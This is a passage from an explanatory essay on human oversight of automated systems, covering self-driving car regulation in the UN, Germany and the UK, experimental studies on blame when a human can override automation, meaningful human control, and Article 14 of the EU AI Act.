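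UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. The driver remains responsible for driving while the system is on and must be able to override it at any time. The manufacturer must help keep the driver engaged, so the car has to monitor the driver's hands and gaze, give increasingly urgent warnings, and eventually stop if the driver doesn't respond. The regulation also addresses how manufacturers describe these systems, so that drivers don't expect too much of them.

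Much of this seems to be a response to Brown's crash. Autopilot measured his attention by the force of his hands on the wheel, and the NTSB objected that a driver can touch the wheel while looking elsewhere. The driver keeps the full duty even when the car monitors him. If anything, monitoring makes a lapse harder to excuse, because the driver will have ignored several warnings first.

UN Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021 and covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads without pedestrians or cyclists. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. While the system is on, it drives the car, and the human has to be available to take over on request. The car checks that somebody is in the driver's seat, belted in and awake.

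A takeover request has to leave the human enough time to respond. If the human does not respond, the car starts a manoeuvre to stop safely, normally at least ten seconds after the request began. If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or swerve by itself. Uber's design in Tempe instead left the operator to respond to an imminent collision, when the operator could do least.

The car must also record when the system was switched on or off, when it asked the human to take over, and when the human overrode it. After Brown's crash, investigators needed Tesla's software to read the car's data, and in Benavides the two sides disputed data evidence. A standard record should settle who was driving, but it can't settle whether the human was able to respond, because a log of a request ten seconds before impact doesn't show what the person saw or understood in that time.

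Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, drivers using a Level 3 system may turn their attention away from the traffic, but must take over without delay when the car requests it or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer cope. The second condition leaves some room for argument, but a driver who looks up from a film and sees smoke coming from the bonnet must act even if the car has made no request.

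### The British user-in-charge

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further and gives the person at the wheel immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives while its self-driving feature is on. It creates a new legal role for this person, the user-in-charge, who is in a position to control an authorised self-driving car but isn't controlling it. If the car runs a red light or hits someone, the authorities deal with the authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer, which had to take responsibility for the car's driving before the government would authorise the car. The regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend the authorisation.

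This immunity has several limits:

- The car must be an authorised one. A Level 2 system doesn't qualify, however well it drives, and its user is an ordinary driver.
- It covers how the car drives. The user-in-charge still has to be fit to drive, and remains responsible for things like insurance, the car's condition and children's seat belts.
- It doesn't last through an ignored takeover request. The car has to give a period of warning, and once that ends, the person is responsible for the driving again.
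- It is an immunity from criminal prosecution. Compensation works separately. Under an Act of 2018, the car's insurer pays the victim of a crash that the car caused while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could confuse people into thinking it can drive itself when it isn't authorised to. A dispute like the one over the name "Autopilot" could therefore arise in Britain without a crash.

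Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government brought forward pilots of driverless taxi- and bus-like services to spring 2026 and said the full system would follow in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, private motorists can't yet rely on user-in-charge immunity in late 2026.

### One crash under each set of rules

Suppose a car is travelling along a motorway at 100 km/h with its automation on. A van has broken down in its lane, and the software doesn't recognise it. The person in the driver's seat is sober and reading a message. The car hits the van and injures the driver inside. This is roughly who would answer for it, taking German law for the Level 3 car and assuming that the British Act is fully in force:

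| The car | What the person had to do | Who answers for the driving | Who compensates the van driver first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, approved under Regulation 171 | Watch the road throughout | The person, as driver | Usually the car's insurer |
| Level 3 under Regulation 157, no takeover request | Stay available, and act if a problem was obvious | Probably not the person, unless there were obvious signs of trouble | The car's insurer, which may claim against the manufacturer |
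| Level 3 under Regulation 157, takeover request ignored | Take over without delay | The person, and perhaps the manufacturer if the car should have stopped by itself | The car's insurer |
| Authorised in Britain, no takeover request | Stay fit to drive and able to respond to a request | The authorised company, which faces the regulator | The car's insurer, which may claim against the company |
| Authorised in Britain, takeover request ignored until the period ended | Take over within the period | The person, as an ordinary driver | The car's insurer |

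In all five rows, the person has a brake pedal and is reading the same message. The answer depends on the duty that came with having the pedal and on whether the car had signalled the person to act. Under all of these rules, the van driver mostly doesn't have to wait for blame to be settled before being compensated.

Other people could well blame a user-in-charge whom the law excuses. Copp and colleagues' participants held Kate only somewhat less responsible when they were told that nobody had to watch the road.

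The British rules also treat acting and not acting very differently. Suppose the user-in-charge happens to look up, sees the van and does nothing. Without a takeover request, the immunity still applies, even though Hank did nearly the same thing on the mountain road. If they instead grab the wheel, miss the van and hit a motorcyclist in the next lane, they have taken control and are responsible for that decision as a driver, although a court would take the emergency into account.

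## What the findings mean for the design of human oversight

The design of an override determines what a person can do when the machine errs, and also affects how much blame that person gets for doing nothing. That blame can be far out of proportion to what the person could have done. The supervisor in the town had a working brake pedal, a duty to use it and only one second to do so. Observers react strongly to the pedal and the duty but seem to make little allowance for the lack of time, so designers can't rely on the public to notice that an override was useless.

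That evidence is about blame. Nobody has shown whether an override changes how competent the human or the machine seems, so designers have no good reason to add or remove one to make either seem more competent.

### One crash under four designs

Suppose a car is driving itself along a country road at 72 km/h. A woman changing a tyre at the roadside is kneeling partly in the lane. She is visible from 120 metres away, a distance the car will cover in six seconds, but the software doesn't recognise her.

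A human supervisor would have much less time than that. A car that had recognised her could wait until it was about 67 metres away and then brake gently, so the supervisor would see nothing wrong until 3.3 seconds before impact. Hard braking takes about 29 metres, so from 1.4 seconds before impact it is too late to stop. That leaves the supervisor 1.9 seconds to realise that the car isn't slowing, decide to act and press the pedal. These figures assume decelerations of 3 metres per second squared for gentle braking and 7 for hard braking. The supervisor could brake earlier to be safe, but would then often brake for people the car had already seen.

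| Design | What the occupant can do in this crash | Safety gained or lost | Likely blame for the occupant | Basis for the prediction about blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human override | Nothing | No rescues, but no bad interventions | Low, but not zero | Data from cars without controls |
| Emergency stop only | Stop the car, if they happen to be watching | Some rescues, some needless stops in traffic | Probably higher than without controls | A guess; no experiment tested it |
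| Override after a takeover request, with a stated time to respond | Very little, because no request comes | Covers the limits that the software can detect, but not the errors it misses | Probably substantial | Partly data; the closest survey didn't mention whether the car made a request |
| Override at any time, with a duty to supervise | Brake, within about 1.9 seconds | Can catch errors the software misses, if the human is still paying attention | High | Data from stories about supervising drivers |

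An occupant without controls cannot stop the car from hitting the woman, and most observers will blame the company. They will probably still blame the occupant somewhat, as participants did with Hank and with passengers in driverless taxis.

How much an emergency stop button helps depends on what it does. If it brakes hard at once, an occupant who is watching could save the woman kneeling at the roadside. If it makes the car pull over, the software that failed to detect her will steer towards her. Most occupants won't be watching, because nobody has asked them to.

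In *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, Avgousti gave 36 people virtual-reality rides in a simulated Level 5 car. Some rides included buttons for alerting the car or intervening. Most participants found the ride with both buttons and explanations the least uncomfortable. Those who liked the buttons also trusted the car more, though people who already trust a car may be more inclined to like its buttons. Avgousti warns that passengers might interrupt a safe manoeuvre. The thesis doesn't cover blame or perceived competence.

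A takeover request works only when the software detects a problem. It suits the end of a motorway or a failed sensor, and giving the occupant more time makes the handover safer. But if the car fails to detect a person, it issues no request, and the occupant goes on reading, as the system allows. Observers may still blame the occupant. The Australian participants blamed the user of such a car about as much as a manual driver, without knowing whether the car had issued a request.

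Only the duty to supervise makes somebody responsible for noticing the woman. An alert driver has a fair chance of saving her, but many drivers won't be alert after the car has driven for an hour without a mistake. The prediction that a driver who fails will be blamed heavily is well supported, since participants gave Kate and Robyn between 60 and 90 points when they had to supervise. Any figure for a driver who was clearly careful but reacted too late is still a guess.

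### Why a useless override can pay

An override that prevents no crashes can still save a carmaker money. Suppose a fleet without controls has 100 crashes a year, each causing $1 million of harm, and courts make the manufacturer pay 90 per cent of it, or $90 million. The manufacturer then adds a brake pedal and tells owners in the manual to take over when necessary, though no owner could react in time. The same 100 crashes happen. If courts now put 40 per cent of the responsibility on the owners, the manufacturer pays $60 million, which is $30 million less than before.

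Suppose the manufacturer could make the override work, perhaps with earlier warnings and a camera that checks where the driver is looking, and so prevent 20 of the crashes. Its bill would fall by $12 million, to $48 million, which is 60 per cent of $80 million. The change would prevent $20 million of harm, but the manufacturer would have no financial reason to spend more than $12 million on it. If it were still paying 90 per cent, the change would save it $18 million. Shifting blame to owners therefore weakens the manufacturer's incentive to improve the override and the software.

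These figures are invented, and the argument holds only if the manufacturer's share falls when the human gets an override. The evidence for that is mixed. Ratings of the manufacturer fell in the manual-mode and Australian studies, but ratings of the machine barely changed in the dilemmas or the triage experiment. None of these studies shows that a manufacturer has added an override to reduce its share, and manufacturers also have an innocent reason to add one, since most buyers want a manual mode.

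### The case for regulation from above

Awad and colleagues contrast regulation from below, through lawsuits and jury verdicts, with regulation from above, through government safety rules that apply before a crash happens.

Awad and colleagues had considered that juries might be too hard on machines, which could delay cars that save lives. They cite earlier work suggesting that people lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same error. But when a human failed to intervene, their results suggested leniency toward the machine. If jurors blame a machine less whenever a human shares control, verdicts will put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix the software, so the researchers conclude that federal rules may be necessary.

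In the national sample, the gap in blame between human and machine was too small to justify taking decisions away from juries. The drop in the machine's blame when the human can override it is more relevant, but the researchers tested that only on Mechanical Turk participants.

Juries also hear much more than a vignette. The jurors in Benavides heard how Tesla had designed and marketed its system. A company that risks punitive damages on that scale has a good reason to fix its product. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash, and regulation from below can come too late for people who bought the car in the meantime.

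Another objection is that a working override prevents harm even if it attracts blame. If the driver brakes for a woman at the roadside, she lives and there is no death to blame anyone for. A designer who removed the brake pedal to protect drivers from blame would be sacrificing her life to do it. The blame findings are therefore a reason to repair or remove an override only if it is useless.

Whether an override is useful is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let e be the number of crashes that the software would cause in a million trips if nobody intervened, c the share of them that the human prevents, and u the number that the human causes by overriding a machine that was right. The override makes the car safer only if

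e × c > u

If the software would cause 50 crashes on its own, and a human prevents 30 per cent of them but causes five others by intervening badly, the override prevents 15 crashes and causes five. If the software improves until it would cause only 10 crashes and the human's behaviour stays the same, the override prevents three and still causes five. A jury sees a single crash, but a regulator can collect these numbers across a whole fleet.

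*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes Elish on aviation, where authorities certify the equipment but not the way pilot and automation work together. If the autopilot did everything its certificate required, only the pilot is left to blame for a failure. The same could happen with cars if regulators tested the software and the brake pedal separately but not whether an ordinary driver can use the pedal in time.

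### What meaningful human control requires

A regulator who wants overrides to work needs a standard specific enough that a car could fail it. One candidate is meaningful human control, the idea that people should keep enough control over automated systems to be responsible for what the systems do. It comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) uses a version by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the reasons of the relevant people, such as a driver's wish not to hit anybody. The tracing condition requires at least one person behind the system's behaviour who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for what it does.

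*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) sets out four properties that later researchers developed from these conditions. First, the system operates only in circumstances where its use is morally acceptable. Second, the human and the machine have compatible representations of each other and of the situation. Third, the human has the ability and authority to control the outcome. Fourth, each of the machine's actions can be linked to a person who knows they are responsible.

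These properties are still too abstract for an inspector to check. The following requirements would make them testable, though a regulator would have to choose the exact thresholds:

| Requirement | A test that a car could fail |
|---|---|
| Enough time | After an hour without incident, 95 out of 100 ordinary drivers who aren't expecting a failure still act soon enough to prevent the crash |
| Information | Drivers can tell whether the car has noticed a hazard while there is still time to act |
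| Authority | One simple movement takes effect at once, and the automation doesn't resist it |
| Training | New users have practised taking over and can name situations that the system can't handle |
| A clear statement of who is in charge | When an examiner asks at random moments in a drive, drivers know whether they or the car are responsible for the driving |
| Records | An investigator can reconstruct what the driver could see, what the car displayed and when each of them acted |

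Giving the driver better information would help the woman at the roadside more than improving the pedal would. If the windscreen marked every person the car had detected, a watchful driver could see from 120 metres away that she was unmarked, and so that the car had not detected her. The driver would then have up to 4.6 seconds to respond, instead of 1.9.

George and colleagues' experiment shows why the tests should measure what drivers do. In a virtual-reality simulator, 24 drivers sat in a partly automated car as it overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. On each of eight automated drives, the software failed without warning to detect a motorcyclist and steered into the motorcyclist's path, and only the driver could prevent a collision. In one mode, the driver and the automation steered together, each applying force to the wheel. In the other, the driver could switch the automated steering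 off with a light push, and it came back on once the driver had stopped pushing for more than a second.

Drivers reacted sooner, used less peak force and kept a larger time margin from the motorcyclist when they steered together with the automation. The researchers detected reactions differently in the two modes, so the reaction times aren't strictly comparable, but this doesn't affect the time margin.

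Only one of 15 predictions about how drivers' feelings would relate to their driving held up. Drivers who had to fight the steering more felt that the car understood them less. Contrary to prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly felt more in control. Manufacturers therefore can't use drivers' reports of feeling in control to show that an override works.

In written answers after the drives, participants said they felt more in control when overriding was easy and less in control when the wheel pushed against them. George and colleagues recommend making interventions effortless, signalling clearly what the automation is about to do, and allocating authority clearly. They treat their results as preliminary because the participants were all young adults from one university community. The participants also knew that the automation might fail, and it failed on every drive, so a bored driver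 on a motorway would probably do worse.

Suryana and colleagues analysed 99 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and its more advanced Full Self-Driving Beta. They assessed tracing by whether drivers stayed alert with their hands on the wheel, were prepared to correct the car, and accepted responsibility for it. Drivers met these criteria inconsistently. But the criteria came from Tesla's instructions, so a driver who followed the manual would pass even in a car that failed too suddenly for anyone to correct. The list above therefore needs a separate requirement that drivers have enough time to correct the car.

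### Drivers who don't know who is in control

Telling drivers who is in charge is harder than it sounds. In *Who's in charge?* (Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues, 2021), 20 people drove a Volvo for about 90 minutes in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco. The car had a Level 2 mode, in which the driver was responsible throughout, and a Level 4 mode for heavy traffic, in which the car was responsible. In Level 4, a test driver was secretly driving from the back seat. When the traffic cleared, the participant had up to a minute to take back control.

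Before setting off, participants got spoken and written explanations of both modes and of their responsibility in each. In interviews after the drive, only two of the 20 had a sense of their responsibility that matched the explanation for both modes. The sample was small, so the true share could be from about 1 to 32 per cent, and all the participants were using the car for the first time. Still, if a personal briefing just before the drive works this badly, a manual is unlikely to work better.

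Some participants felt less responsible in Level 2 mode because the car steered so well that it didn't seem to need them. This mistake is dangerous because nobody else was watching the road. An icon told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but many overlooked it until the car sounded a chime.

Some participants made the opposite mistake and felt responsible in Level 4 mode. Ten said this was because they were in the driver's seat, and four mentioned that they could switch the system on and off. Novakazi and colleagues treat this feeling of responsibility as a sign of confusion about the modes. For some participants it may instead have been a moral opinion, because a person can know that the car is driving and still think, as many observers of crashes seem to, that whoever sits in the driver's seat should be held responsible.

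Designers should make it obvious from the car's behaviour who is in control. In the Volvo's Level 4 mode, the steering wheel locked and the display changed to offer apps such as YouTube, so drivers were unlikely to think they had to supervise. The Level 2 mode gave mixed signals, because the car steered itself while displaying an icon that meant the driver should steer.

Meeting all six requirements might not change public opinion much. Observers barely changed how responsible they held Robyn when she lacked the ability to intervene, and the nurse in the triage study was not judged detectably less responsible when her hospital had set up the system badly. The requirements would help mainly by preventing crashes and by giving investigators and courts evidence of whether a driver could have intervened.

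### Oversight outside cars

The driving studies cover a narrow kind of oversight, in which one person watches one machine and a crash makes the mistake obvious. The same increase in blame has appeared in studies that used stories about surgery, radiology, investment and hospital triage, so it probably isn't limited to cars. But most of those stories also involve one overseer and one disastrous decision.

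In practice, oversight is often shared among several people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital in which a radiologist corrects an AI's report on a single patient, developers watch for a gradual decline in its accuracy, and a compliance officer can demand retraining. Only the radiologist resembles Hank. If the AI misses a haemorrhage because its accuracy has been slipping for months, the developers had a better chance than the radiologist to prevent the error, but the radiologist's name is on the report. No experiment described so far tests how observers would divide blame among the three.

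Gaube and colleagues distinguish three jobs of an overseer, each with different demands. In a handover, the human takes over when the AI reaches its limits. In error detection, the human has to notice bad outputs without any warning. The most demanding job, which they call synergy, is to correct the AI when it is wrong and not intervene when it is right, so that the pair does better than either would alone. A takeover request helps only with handovers, whether the AI is driving a car or reading a scan.

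Outside driving, the shortage of time often comes from the number of decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who checks 300 of an AI system's proposals a day. An eight-hour day without breaks leaves 96 seconds for each. The reviewer has the authority to reject any proposal but seldom has the time or information to know which to reject. The book treats the stream of approvals as evidence that the oversight design has failed, and argues that responsibility stays with the organisation. It adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between the party an AI agent works for and the person who reviewed its decisions.

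Overseers themselves seem to notice when they have no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. They had up to seven seconds to choose among six actions, but for some participants an AI had greyed out all but four, two or one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed regardless of what they chose. People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, and these three groups did not differ significantly from one another.

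Participants could also reject every action, so even those with one option could formally refuse the AI's choice. But rejecting everything couldn't save the drone, and they did it in under two per cent of all decisions. Faas and colleagues call such an option a pseudo-choice and think it shouldn't count as human oversight.

The safest arrangement, however, was the one that gave people no meaningful choice. Before the final crash, participants made better decisions only when the AI left them a single action, because this AI never removed the right one. Faas and colleagues question whether the law should insist on human oversight when an AI is that reliable. The same arrangement would be dangerous with an AI that sometimes removed the right action.

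These ratings come from the overseers, not observers. If observers react to a pseudo-choice as they reacted to an unused manual mode, they will blame an overseer for a crash that the overseer feels they could not have prevented. The researchers could easily test this by showing recordings of the drone task to other people and asking them the same questions.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

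The European Union legally requires an override in many AI systems, though not directly in cars. Article 14 of its AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, and the oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

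As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

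Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers information and authority fairly well, and Article 26 covers training by requiring the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 sets no minimum time in which to act, though a regulator could still argue that a button nobody can press in time fails the test of *effective* oversight. The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but a log of what the system did may not show whether the overseer could have stopped it.

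The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them without changing the wording of Article 14. The National Law Review reports that the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

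Cars are in neither group. *Annex I* of the European Union's AI Act lists product laws, including two regulations on motor vehicles, both in Section B. Only a few articles of the Act apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 14 isn't one of them. This exception was already in the original text, before the 2026 changes.

A car must instead pass type approval, in which an authority checks a model against safety and environmental rules before it goes on sale, as Squire Patton Boggs' *AI Act and the Auto Sector* explains. The UN regulations on Level 2 and Level 3 systems are part of this process. The AI Act may still influence it, because the European Commission must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, when it writes certain new rules for vehicles. Software that helps to manage road traffic can count as a stand-alone high-risk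 system. From December 2027, Article 14 could therefore apply to a system that controls traffic lights but not to one that drives a car.
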